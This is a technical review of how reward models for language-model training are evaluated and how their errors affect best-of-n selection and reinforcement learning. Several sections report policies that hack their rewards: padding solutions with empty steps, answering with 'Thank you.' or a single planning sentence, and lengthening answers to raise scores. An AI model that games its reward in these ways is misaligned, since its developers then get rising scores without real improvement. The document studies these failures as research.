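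Even a small mismatch can matter. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu models all descend from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap, and four other sets of benchmark scores predicted PPO results no better. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a leading reward model's recipe to their own base model rather than simply download the leading model.

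They don't establish why the mismatch hurts. They found that reward models rank text from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models do, but this preference doesn't obviously account for a loss of five points. The whole comparison is also limited because they report only the best checkpoint from each set of PPO runs, which hides any later decline. The similar results of the nine matched reward models therefore don't show that they would hold up equally well under longer training.

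### A test of gaps

The sixth domain of RewardBench 2, Ties, measures the gaps between scores as well as their order. Its 102 prompts each have many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model gets credit for scoring every right answer above every wrong one, and further credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers.

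Suppose a reward model gives red 3.0, green 2.8, blue 2.5 and the wrong answer, brown, 1.0. The right answers' scores differ by at most 0.5, and the lowest is 1.5 above brown's, so the model passes both parts of the test. If red scored 6.0 instead, the order would be the same, but the right answers' scores would differ by up to 3.5 and the model would fail the second part. Best-of-n would return a right answer in either case, as long as the samples included one. Training to the optimum with β = 1 would multiply the odds of red against blue by 1.6 in the first case and by 33 in the second, so the second policy would answer "red" almost every time. Malik and colleagues included the test because the push towards right answers should be stronger than the push towards one arbitrary favourite among them.

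The reward model with the best overall score, 84.1, got 81.2 on Ties, while a language-model judge with an overall score of 80.5 got 90.6. Ties scores correlated relatively weakly with best-of-16 results, which the team attributes to the seven tests not requiring the skill Ties measures.

### How a narrow spread slows training

Ties compares some gaps with others. The overall size of the gaps matters too, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, set out to prove. They work with reward variance, which for a prompt x, a policy π and a reward model r is

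Var = E[(r(x, y) − r̄)²] = ½ E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²]

where y and y′ are responses that the policy writes independently and r̄ is their average score. The second form shows that the variance is half the average squared gap between two of the policy's own responses. It is low when the reward model gives similar scores to everything the policy is likely to write, even if it separates other responses widely.

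To see why low variance slows training, take a simplified policy with one adjustable number, or logit, for each possible response. Raising a logit makes that response more probable. The slope of the average score with respect to the logit of response y is

π(y) · (r(y) − r̄)

so a response gets a strong push only if it is reasonably probable and its score is far from the average. Squaring the slopes and adding them up gives Σ π(y)² (r(y) − r̄)². A squared probability is never larger than the probability itself, so this sum can't exceed Σ π(y) (r(y) − r̄)², which is the variance. The steepest slope available is therefore no greater than the standard deviation of the scores. When the variance is close to zero, training starts on nearly flat ground.

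A flat start might not matter if the ground soon became steeper. The main work in the proof is to rule this out by showing that the higher-order derivatives are small as well. The resulting theorem gives a minimum time for the expected reward to rise by a fixed amount:

time ≥ C · (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The average is over the training prompts, and C depends on the size of the rise, the KL penalty, the maximum length of a response and the network. The bound holds for a rise in any reward, including true quality. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time grows tenfold. The theorem doesn't imply that high variance will make training fast. It also assumes tiny steps along the exact gradient, which real training can only estimate from samples.

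### Two scorers with the same order

For example, suppose a policy writes responses A, B and C to a prompt with equal probability, and almost never writes D, which is gibberish. The wide scorer reproduces true quality exactly. The narrow scorer ranks all four responses correctly but uses nearly all of its range to separate D from the other three. The third scorer spreads its scores widely but swaps B and C.

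| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality, and wide scorer | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1 |
| Narrow scorer | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.46 | −1 |
| Swapped scorer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1 |

Best-of-n returns the same response with the wide scorer as with the narrow one. In training, the wide scorer has a reward variance of 0.107 and the narrow one 0.00107. One step of size 1 raises the probability of A from 33.3% to 37.9% with the wide scorer and to 33.8% with the narrow one. The narrow scorer's slopes stay ten times smaller at every point along the way, so training takes ten times as many small steps to reach any given quality. (The theorem's minimum time grows by a factor of only 4.6, the cube root of 100. It is a floor, and the real slowdown can be worse.)

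The swapped scorer misranks B and C, one of the three likely pairs, so best-of-2 always picks the worse response when choosing between them. Yet at the start of training, the swapped scorer raises true quality five times as fast as the narrow scorer. When responses are equally probable, the initial speed is proportional to the covariance between score and true quality, which is their correlation multiplied by their standard deviations. The swapped scorer's correlation with true quality is half the narrow scorer's, but its scores have ten times the standard deviation.

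Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for the simplified policy. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that improves true quality arbitrarily slowly, and another that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly but improves it quickly. The inaccurate model gives a high score to one very good response and a much lower score to everything else. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models lead to fast training and others to slow training, so they don't conclude that accuracy is harmful.

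Which reward model is best also depends on the policy. Suppose a much weaker policy writes only C and D, each half the time. The narrow scorer now has the larger gap, 1.46 against 1.1, so it trains this policy faster. A benchmark that ranks reward models without considering the policy can't capture this reversal. This could partly explain why reward models with a Llama base did badly with a Tulu policy, although Malik and colleagues did not measure the variance in their PPO runs.

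### Testing the theory on language models

Razin and colleagues tested their theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for true quality. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences and varied the share of training pairs that came from the policy's own responses, from none to all. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with the gaps between its scores compressed, so its accuracy was perfect but its variance was low. They then used RLOO to train the policy against each of these six models and against unmodified ArmoRM. RLOO compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses to the same prompt and does not divide by the spread of those scores.

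Training with the compressed model was much slower than with the less accurate ones, as the theory predicts. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

These correlations need careful interpretation because they come from only six reward models, one of them an artificially compressed copy of ArmoRM. Among the other five, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rose together, from 0.31 and 58.7% when the training pairs included none of the policy's responses to 0.63 and 66.0% when they included only those, so either could explain the faster training. The negative correlation with accuracy depends on the compressed copy. Comparing ArmoRM with that copy is cleaner because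 the two rank every pair identically but differ in variance, 0.256 against 0.111.

Even among the ordinary reward models, accuracy on other models' responses was a poor predictor of success as a training reward. Of the five, the one trained on none of the policy's responses had the highest accuracy on a public dataset (76.2%) and the lowest on the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues report that reward models with this pattern of accuracy give poor results and tend to cause reward hacking.

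In the first couple of passes, training against one of the learned reward models raised true quality faster than training against ArmoRM, although ArmoRM defined true quality. That lead disappeared with longer training, because true quality levelled off earlier with a learned reward model than with ArmoRM, and sometimes fell.

A second experiment trained several Pythia and Llama policies against four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. One of the four, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance with every policy, so developers choosing by variance alone would have picked it. Training against it produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and true quality did not rise to match.

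### What dividing by the spread does

Razin and colleagues tried to correct a narrow spread in preliminary experiments by multiplying all the scores by a constant, but saw the same trends as before. In practice, training estimates the gradient from a handful of responses. When the true gradient is tiny, the estimate is mostly noise, and multiplying the scores enlarges the noise along with the gradient.

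GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a more targeted remedy. In the example with responses A, B and C, it makes the wide and narrow scorers identical. It therefore removes the problem for a scorer without errors, unless all the scores in a group are equal. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) notes that there is no gradient in that case.

Learned scores contain errors, and GRPO enlarges small differences whether or not they are real. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) works out an extreme case in which seven of eight responses have the same score and one scores slightly higher. After normalisation, the higher one gets 2.47 and the others get −0.35, the same values as if it were the only right answer.

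Suppose a reward model's random error has a standard deviation of 0.05. On a prompt where the responses' true quality has a standard deviation of 0.5, error makes up 1% of the variance in scores. On a prompt where true quality has a standard deviation of 0.04, error makes up 61%. GRPO scales each prompt's scores to the same total variance, so the second prompt influences the policy as much as the first, even though most of the variance in its scores is error.

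*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes this argument for Bradley-Terry reward models and reports that training improved without the division when scores were noisy and close together. The division made little difference on mathematics problems with noiseless rewards of 0 or 1. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of noise, the smallest possible error in GRPO's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the number of responses times the reward variance. If the variance halves, a developer needs twice as many responses per prompt to keep the same minimum error.

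Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch of prompts. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* shows that each prompt then counts in proportion to its share of the batch's reward variance. This reduces the influence of prompts where the differences in score are mostly noise, but also of prompts where the reward model has compressed real differences. A developer can't tell from the scores alone which has happened. Even with normalisation, the choice of reward model depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues found this again when they repeated their comparison of policies with GRPO.

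### Which ranking errors matter

Accuracy counts all ranking errors equally, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) argues that some errors affect reinforcement learning more than others. Its analysis starts from the same slope, π(y) · (r(y) − r̄). An error on a response the policy almost never generates has little effect, because π(y) is close to zero. An error on a response that still scores below average is usually harmless too, because training makes that response less likely.

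Some reward model errors help training. Suppose a policy writes an excellent response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true qualities of 1, 0.8 and −1. Training on true quality pushes the mediocre response up about 17 times as hard as the excellent one because it is more common. The policy can then get stuck on the mediocre response for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre response −1 would prevent this, since only the excellent response would score above average.

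The same error would also make best-of-n perform badly, because the excellent response appears in only 15% of sets of 16 samples. In the other 85%, the reward model couldn't distinguish the mediocre response from the bad ones, so its choice between them would be arbitrary.

Shang and colleagues trained four small policies against 13 reward models and again used ArmoRM as the measure of true quality. Accuracy predicted the gain in true quality poorly, even though they measured accuracy on the training prompts. They then tried a version of accuracy that did not count ranking errors when all the worse responses scored below the policy's average. It usually predicted the gain better, but no version had a correlation above 0.4 with the gain, and in some settings the correlation was negative.

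Two other reports suggest that accuracy may miss how easily a policy can exploit a reward model and whether a judge's reasons are sound. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models of different sizes in training a 7-billion-parameter policy. A higher score on the original RewardBench did not always lead to better results on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark, and how easily the policy could exploit the reward model mattered more. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its scores by writing longer answers, while with the 72-billion-parameter one, answer length was much more stable. *R-Align* (2026) examines judges that explain their verdicts. The share of correct verdicts predicted training success only weakly, but on one dataset a measure that also required sound reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with training success. A judge can pick the right response in a test pair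 because of an irrelevant feature, which may not help it judge the responses a policy produces in training.

### Evidence on the other side

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, found that accuracy does predict success, as measured by people's judgments of the trained policies. Nine reward models scored the same responses, 16 for each of 8,000 prompts, all written by one policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each prompt, each reward model labeled its top-scoring response "chosen" and a response from a randomly drawn rank "rejected". The team trained a separate copy of the policy on each reward model's pairs with DPO, which learns directly from preference pairs. They then put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous responses, and collected 12,190 votes.

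They compared these results with measures from their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. Accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they gave most weight to the kinds of prompt on which each reward model was weakest, perhaps because training can exploit a weakness in any one area. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes.

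This is good evidence about real users' preferences, but the experiment tests the reward models as filters that create preference pairs, not as training rewards. DPO gets only the labels, which depend on the order of the 16 responses, so reward variance could not have affected the outcome. Frick and colleagues caution that PPO may require different properties in a reward model. The sample is also very small. With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the team had many measures to search for the best predictor.

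They also measured how closely each reward model's ranking of 20 language models matched the ranking from human votes, and found almost no correlation between this measure and the reward model's success in DPO. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with voters on only 56.6% of individual comparisons on hard prompts, but its ranking of the 20 models had a correlation of 0.95 with theirs. For InternLM2-7B-Reward, the figures were 62.1% and 0.76. The policy trained with the InternLM reward model got an Arena score of 1204, while the one trained with the Skywork model got 1173, slightly below the untrained policy's 1178. Errors on individual responses can cancel out in an average over thousands of prompts, but each wrong label still enters the training set. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a shorter account of the project, Frick, Li and colleagues suggest that accuracy may be a suitable criterion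 for choosing a reward model for training, and rank correlation for choosing one for evaluation.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reward model's accuracy on its benchmark predicts success in both best-of-n and PPO. Each pair in the benchmark contains two good responses, only one of which meets a particular user's stated needs. The experiments used six reward models with a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and a larger language model judged the results. On one measure of agreement between rankings, the benchmark scored 0.92 for best-of-16 and 0.93 for PPO, well above two earlier benchmarks of personal preference.

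That measure gives most of its weight to the top of the ranking. With six reward models, putting the right one first gives two-thirds of the maximum score, and the benchmark did so. The ordinary rank correlations were 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. With six items, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The least accurate of the six, InternLM2-1.8B, came second for both best-of-16 and PPO.

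The six reward models ranked in the same order in best-of-16 and PPO, except that fourth and fifth place were swapped. Both orders matched the accuracy ranking much less closely, so in this experiment a best-of-16 trial would have been a better guide to PPO than the benchmark was. But it would not have revealed PPO's failures, because all six reward models improved on the untrained policy in best-of-16, while two of the six policies had a lower average than the untrained one after PPO. Ma and colleagues had set the KL penalty to zero, so nothing kept the policy near its starting point. With the largest reward model, InternLM2-20B, the score on arts and entertainment questions rose from 0.123 to 0.150 in best-of-16 but fell to 0.007 after PPO.

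## Why can a scorer of reasoning steps help search and harm training?

Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, can do well in best-of-n and badly in reinforcement learning, as can some of the reward models that Ma and colleagues tested. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude that process reward models are often better than outcome reward models at selecting answers and guiding search, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear. Part of the reason is that developers usually combine the step scores one way to rank solutions and another way to train on them.

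### From many scores to one

A process reward model gives a ten-step solution ten scores, typically between 0 and 1. To rank finished solutions, a developer combines the scores into one number, usually by taking the lowest, the product or the last. The lowest score or the product makes sense if each score estimates whether a step is correct, because one wrong step spoils the solution. If a score instead estimates the chance that the solution so far will lead to the right answer, the last one already takes the earlier steps into account. For ranking, the choice often matters little. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, compared the last score with the product in best-of-8 for four policies, and average accuracy differed by at most one point.

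Step scores can also guide a search before any solution is finished. In beam search, the system keeps a few partial solutions, samples several next steps for each, and continues from the highest-scoring steps.

Reinforcement learning traditionally credits each step with its *return*, which is its own reward plus all later ones, sometimes discounted. Without a discount, the whole solution earns the sum of its step scores. The table shows what happens when a policy adds ten empty steps, such as "Let us continue", to a solution. An empty step contains no mistake, so suppose a scorer of correctness gives it 0.95.

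| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last | Average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 3.5 |
| Sound, padded | the same, then ten of 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 13.0 |
| Flawed | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 2.9 |
| Flawed, padded | the same, then ten of 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 12.4 |
| One empty step | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

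Every positive step score raises the sum, so the padded, flawed solution scores more than three times as high as the concise, sound one. Extra steps can never raise the minimum, but the minimum can favor responses that leave steps out. In the last row, a response with a single empty step scores higher than the sound solution. Neither weakness does much harm in best-of-n, because a policy not trained against the scorer rarely writes ten empty steps or omits the solution. Reinforcement learning makes such responses more common as soon as the policy produces a few of them.

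### Padding with empty steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave the first clear demonstration in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with PPO on mathematics questions. The basic reward depended on whether the final answer was correct. In separate runs, they added either an outcome reward model's score or a process reward model's step scores. To label a step for the process reward model, they had a language model write eight continuations and counted the step as correct if any of them reached the right answer. Under this rule, an empty step counts as correct whenever the solution before it can still lead to the right answer.

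The table gives accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, both when the policy always picks the most probable next word and when it samples at random.

| Training reward | Most probable words | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Correctness | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Correctness + outcome score | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| Correctness + step scores, after one epoch | 11.16 | 14.68 |
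| Correctness + step scores with Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Correctness + step scores with Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Correctness + step scores with both | 31.44 | 28.20 |

The outcome reward model made no difference, probably because it estimates something that the correctness check already measures exactly. The process reward model cut accuracy to less than half the starting model's. The policy had learned to write long series of short steps, some just a single word or an emoji. One such solution had a return of 146.42. Its first steps, "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", scored 0.98 and 0.97. Near the end, the step "nothing" scored only 0.13, but that still added to the return.

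The correctness reward was too small to prevent this. In Gao and colleagues' training set-up, a right answer earned 5 points and each step's score was added once, so six empty steps scored at 0.95 would have earned 5.7 points, more than solving the problem. Standardising the step scores only delayed the damage, with accuracy falling from 29.66% after two epochs to 12.36% after five.

Two obvious remedies, a fixed penalty per step and dividing by the number of steps, can also fail. Gao and colleagues repeated parts of a correct solution and found that the padded version could still get the higher return under either one. Division fails because adding a step that scores above the solution's average raises that average, as the "Average" column above shows.

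### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues' two repairs put a ceiling on what a solution can earn from step scores. **Clip** subtracts a threshold η from each score s and caps the result at zero:

reward for step k = min(s_k − η, 0)

No step reward is positive, so adding steps cannot raise the total. With η = 0.7, the sound solution in the first table earns 0 with or without padding, and the flawed one earns −0.5. But an empty response also earns 0, the maximum, so only the correctness reward gives the policy a reason to solve the problem.

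**Delta** rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's. In a solution with K steps, the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last gets nothing, because the correctness check covers it. The total is

(s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) + … + (s_{K−2} − s_{K−1}) + s_{K−1} = s₁

Everything cancels except the first step's score, which is at most 1. The sound solution earns 0.9 whether it has four or fourteen steps. If the sum starts at step k, s_k is left. Each step therefore gets credit for its own score and for the final answer, but later steps can't add to its return.

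Both repairs prevented the collapse, but the repaired step scores had a modest effect on accuracy. Gao and colleagues trained six Qwen models on the correctness reward, with and without these scores. Adding the scores changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.9 points when the models always chose the most probable next word, and by +0.4 to +1.8 points with random sampling.

### Training on the worst step

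Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, asked why training should add up the scores at all when search usually takes their minimum. Their method, PURE, credits every step up to the worst one with the worst step's score, and gives later steps nothing. To do this without rewriting the training code, they multiply each score by a weight before adding:

weight of step k = exp(−s_k / T) / Σ_j exp(−s_j / T)

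The weights sum to 1, and a small T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. With their setting of T = 0.1, the flawed solution's scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 combine to 0.202, close to the minimum of 0.2. The approximation is looser when the scores are close together, but the total still can't exceed the highest score.

The process reward model reached 62.6% accuracy when choosing among 1,024 answers to each MATH problem, compared with 57.4% for taking the most common answer. But summing the same model's step scores to make a training reward for Qwen2.5-Math-7B made training collapse at step 25. By step 80 the policy averaged about 30 on five benchmarks, down from 39.5 before training.

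The policy learned to plan and never solve because the scorer gave high scores to steps that planned the solution and low scores to steps that carried it out wrongly. Padding did not cause this collapse. Summing the scores lets a planning step gain from the high scores of the planning steps after it, while taking the minimum means one wrong step lowers the return of every step that led to it.

Minimum-form training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and its best checkpoint averaged 49.3, compared with 48.3 for training on checked answers alone. But around step 270, the process reward rose while accuracy fell sharply, because the policy had begun to produce empty or irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday." Cheng and colleagues saw this kind of failure in every run that used step scores alone.

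### Rewarding progress

Process reward models with automatic labels often estimate the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) instead rewards each step for how much it changes that chance. If the chance starts at 0.3 and three steps move it to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, their rewards are +0.2, −0.1 and +0.5. The total, 0.6, is the final chance minus the initial one, however many steps there are. A step that restates the question leaves the chance at 0.3 and gets no reward, whereas rewarding the chance itself would add 0.3 for each repetition.

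The chance of success depends on which model finishes the solution. Setlur and colleagues call this model the *prover* and argue that it should differ from the policy being trained. Standard algorithms already work out the policy's own progress from its final results, so rewarding that progress again gives the same update as the outcome reward. A very strong prover can succeed from almost any starting point, so the progress of nearly every step is close to zero. A very weak prover is just as uninformative because it fails from every starting point. When Setlur and colleagues trained on a strong prover's raw chances of success instead of progress, the policy did nothing but rephrase the question.

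A suitable prover can be as simple as best-of-4 applied to the policy itself, which turns a success chance of p into 1 − (1 − p)⁴. If two steps leave the policy with chances of 0.10 and 0.02, best-of-4 raises them to 0.34 and 0.08, so the gap grows from 0.08 to 0.27. With a stronger policy, best-of-32 would raise chances of 0.5 and 0.3 to almost exactly 1, almost eliminating the gap.

In experiments with Google's Gemma models, Setlur and colleagues added progress to the outcome score. Beam search with this combination was more than 8% more accurate than best-of-n with an outcome reward model. Reinforcement learning with it improved accuracy by more than 7% over the outcome reward alone and needed about a sixth as many samples. The same reward design worked for both search and training, as R-AIRL's reasoning reward also does, but the best prover differed. Search worked best with best-of-4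 as the prover. For training, they tried two fixed models as provers, and the smaller one worked better even for the larger policy.

### Errors that a better rule leaves in place

No rule for combining step scores can correct a scorer that gives high scores to worthless text. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen policy with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, using step scores as the only reward. They used two scorers and did not sum the step scores for either. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which looks for the first error, they used the minimum step score. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy answered every problem with one sentence saying it would solve it step by step (last row of the first table).

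For a Skywork scorer, which estimates the chance of success, the reward was the last step's score. It rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. On new problems, the average reward was 0.246 for the untrained policy's solutions and 0.641 for the trained policy's. Rephrasing the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics reduced their average to 0.472, so 43% of the gain depended on wording. The training problems were far too hard for the policy, so there were almost no correct solutions to reinforce. The experiment shows that the reward can rise without any improvement in reasoning, but it provides little evidence about training on problems the policy can sometimes solve.

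Gadetsky and colleagues' experiment separates scorer errors from the combining rule more cleanly. They trained two process reward models from the same language model on the same solutions, one using human labels for each step and the other using only the language model's own probabilities that steps were right or wrong. In best-of-8, where a perfect selector would have reached 69.1%, the two scored 60.0% and 60.1%. Eight other process reward models all scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so this test barely distinguished any of them.

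They then trained against each scorer, using PURE's minimum-form rule both times. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy, training against the labeled scorer collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations, while training against the unlabeled one ran for all 532 iterations without visible reward hacking. With the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, both runs failed. The first failed at about iteration 30, when the policy wrote empty or nonsensical replies, and the second at about iteration 100, when the policy wrote one sensible step and stopped. Since the combining rule was the same, the difference must come from how the scorers score text that appears only during training. Gadetsky and colleagues don't yet know why the unlabeled scorer lasted longer.

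Cheng and colleagues trace the empty replies to the scorers' left-to-right processing of text, which means they score "Thank you." without any information about whether a solution follows. Such replies are also unlikely to appear among the scorer's training solutions. This is one form of overoptimisation, in which a score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, and it needs a different remedy from Clip or the minimum. One option is to keep training the scorer on the policy's current solutions, as PRIME does, a method described in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

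### Scoring a solution without the question

Some of these errors may arise because the scores depend little on the problem. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed or altered parts of the input to several reward models for reasoning and then repeated best-of-n. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. The Skywork scorers chose among 16 answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the Llama scorers among 8 answers from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

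| Scorer | No selection | Normal input | Question removed | Questions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, process | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B, process | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 8B, outcome | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B, process | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

When the question was removed from their input, the scorers kept 71% to 93% of the gain from selection. Pairing solutions with the wrong questions did much more harm, and made selection with the Llama scorers worse than no selection. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly measure whether the input is consistent, not whether the reasoning solves the problem.

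That conclusion may be a little too strong. Solutions usually repeat the important numbers from the question, so removing the question removes less information than it seems to. The shuffling results also show that the scorers use a question when they have one. Tiwari and colleagues found a similar pattern in the scores themselves, which fell more when the question contradicted the solution than when it was missing. Removing the question lowered the average score by 0.07 for the Qwen scorer and 0.20 for a Skywork one, while changing the numbers in the question lowered it by 0.85 and 0.45.

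This is a minor weakness for best-of-n, because all the candidates answer the same question and the scorer needs the question mainly to catch a misreading. It is more serious in training, where a policy can avoid contradictions by saying little about the problem or by coherently solving an easier one. A data filter with a fixed cut-off could also admit coherent solutions to misread problems, and an average score could overstate the quality of a system that often writes them.

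### Adding step scores to checked answers

In mathematics and programming, developers can often check the final answer automatically. According to *VeriGate* (2026), a trustworthy check is hard to exploit but gives no information about individual steps, while step scores give that information but may be biased or exploitable. Whether a learned step reward adds anything to a check therefore depends on how the developer combines the two.

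Cheng and colleagues used minimum-form step scores on all the training problems and supplied correct answers for only a tenth of them. The best checkpoint of Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 53.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 48.3 when they checked every answer and used no step scores. However, 4.5 of those 5 points come from one benchmark, AMC23, which has only 40 problems. Two other Qwen models gained 3.8 and 2.7 points, spread more evenly across the benchmarks. When they doubled the weight of the step scores, training collapsed at step 365, after the policy began writing long, repetitive solutions that still passed the answer check.

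Gadetsky and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with their unlabeled scorer as the only reward. The model averaged 47.3% on three benchmarks, compared with 43.2% when trained on checked answers. Adding answer checks for a tenth of the problems gave an average of 47.2%.

Other methods limit how much the step scores can influence the total. One of the rewards in *ScalePRM* (2025) gives 80% of the weight to a verdict on the whole solution and 20% to the steps. Each step scores +1 or −1, and the sum is divided by the number of steps, so padding a solution with extra steps can't raise the step total above 1.

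*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) focuses on wrong solutions that read well. For each question, the method subtracts the average process score of the wrong solutions from each one's score. In one example, a fluent solution to an optimisation problem assumed without justification that all four variables were equal and got the wrong answer. Its process score was 0.736 and the average for wrong solutions was 0.643, so its bonus shrank to 0.093. It still ranked above worse attempts, but the bonuses for wrong solutions averaged zero.

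With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 74.9% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. Training on checked answers alone reached 69.7%, even with twice as many samples per question. Both figures are averages over ten random seeds, so the comparison is more reliable than most in this area. But the subtraction also strengthens the reward for correctness. If every solution had a process score of 0.7, the scores would contain no information about the steps, yet right answers would still get 0.7 and wrong ones would drop to zero. Some of the 5-point gain may therefore come from a larger reward for right answers.

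## What happens to a scorer's errors as selection or training pushes harder?

Several process reward models chose well among ordinary solutions but gave high scores to "Thank you." once training had produced that response. Every scorer rates some responses too high and others too low, so a method that favours high scores also favours responses that the scorer overrates. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

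Suppose that true quality and the scorer's error are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Best-of-16 then returns a response with an average score of 2.50 and an average true quality of 1.25. With best-of-1,000, the average score is 4.58 and the average true quality is 2.29. On average, error makes up half of the score in both cases, but true quality still rises with the larger n.

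Quality falls only if the scorer's errors are worse among the responses it scores highest. Suppose that 1% of a policy's responses share a flaw that makes the scorer rate them above all others. Best-of-n then returns a flawed response 4% of the time at n = 4, 15% at n = 16 and 63% at n = 100. The flaw would barely affect the scorer's measured accuracy on random pairs, because only 2% of pairs contain a flawed response.

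Best-of-n can only return responses the policy already writes, and it makes no response more than n times as likely. A flaw that occurs once in a million responses would appear in at most about one in 60,000 results of best-of-16. Training has no such limit, because each update changes what the policy writes. If slightly longer answers score slightly higher, training makes them common, and the updated policy then samples even longer ones. After enough updates, the policy may write answers unlike anything in the scorer's training data.

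### How far best-of-n moves the policy

Researchers measure this movement with the KL divergence from the starting policy, the same quantity that appears in the training penalty. For best-of-n, it depends only on n. The KL is the average logarithm of n · uⁿ⁻¹, the factor by which selection raises a response's probability when it outscores a share u of the policy's responses. Over the responses that best-of-n returns, log u averages −1/n, so

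KL = log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. It assumes no ties but otherwise holds for any scorer, even one that assigns random scores, so it measures how much selection took place, not whether it helped.

### The curves of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes with a policy's distance from its starting point. Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller scorers with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each scorer, with best-of-n and with PPO.

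In both jobs, true quality rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL, they fitted these curves to the gain in true quality:

- best-of-n: d(α − β · d)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β · log d)

The constants α and β differ between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Roughly, α reflects how fast quality rises at first, and β how strongly the scorer's errors then lower it. Larger scorers had a smaller β. The team chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when tested up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

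Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute most of β to text unlike the scorer's training data. As in the first example above, independent, normally distributed error would reduce the gain but never reverse it.

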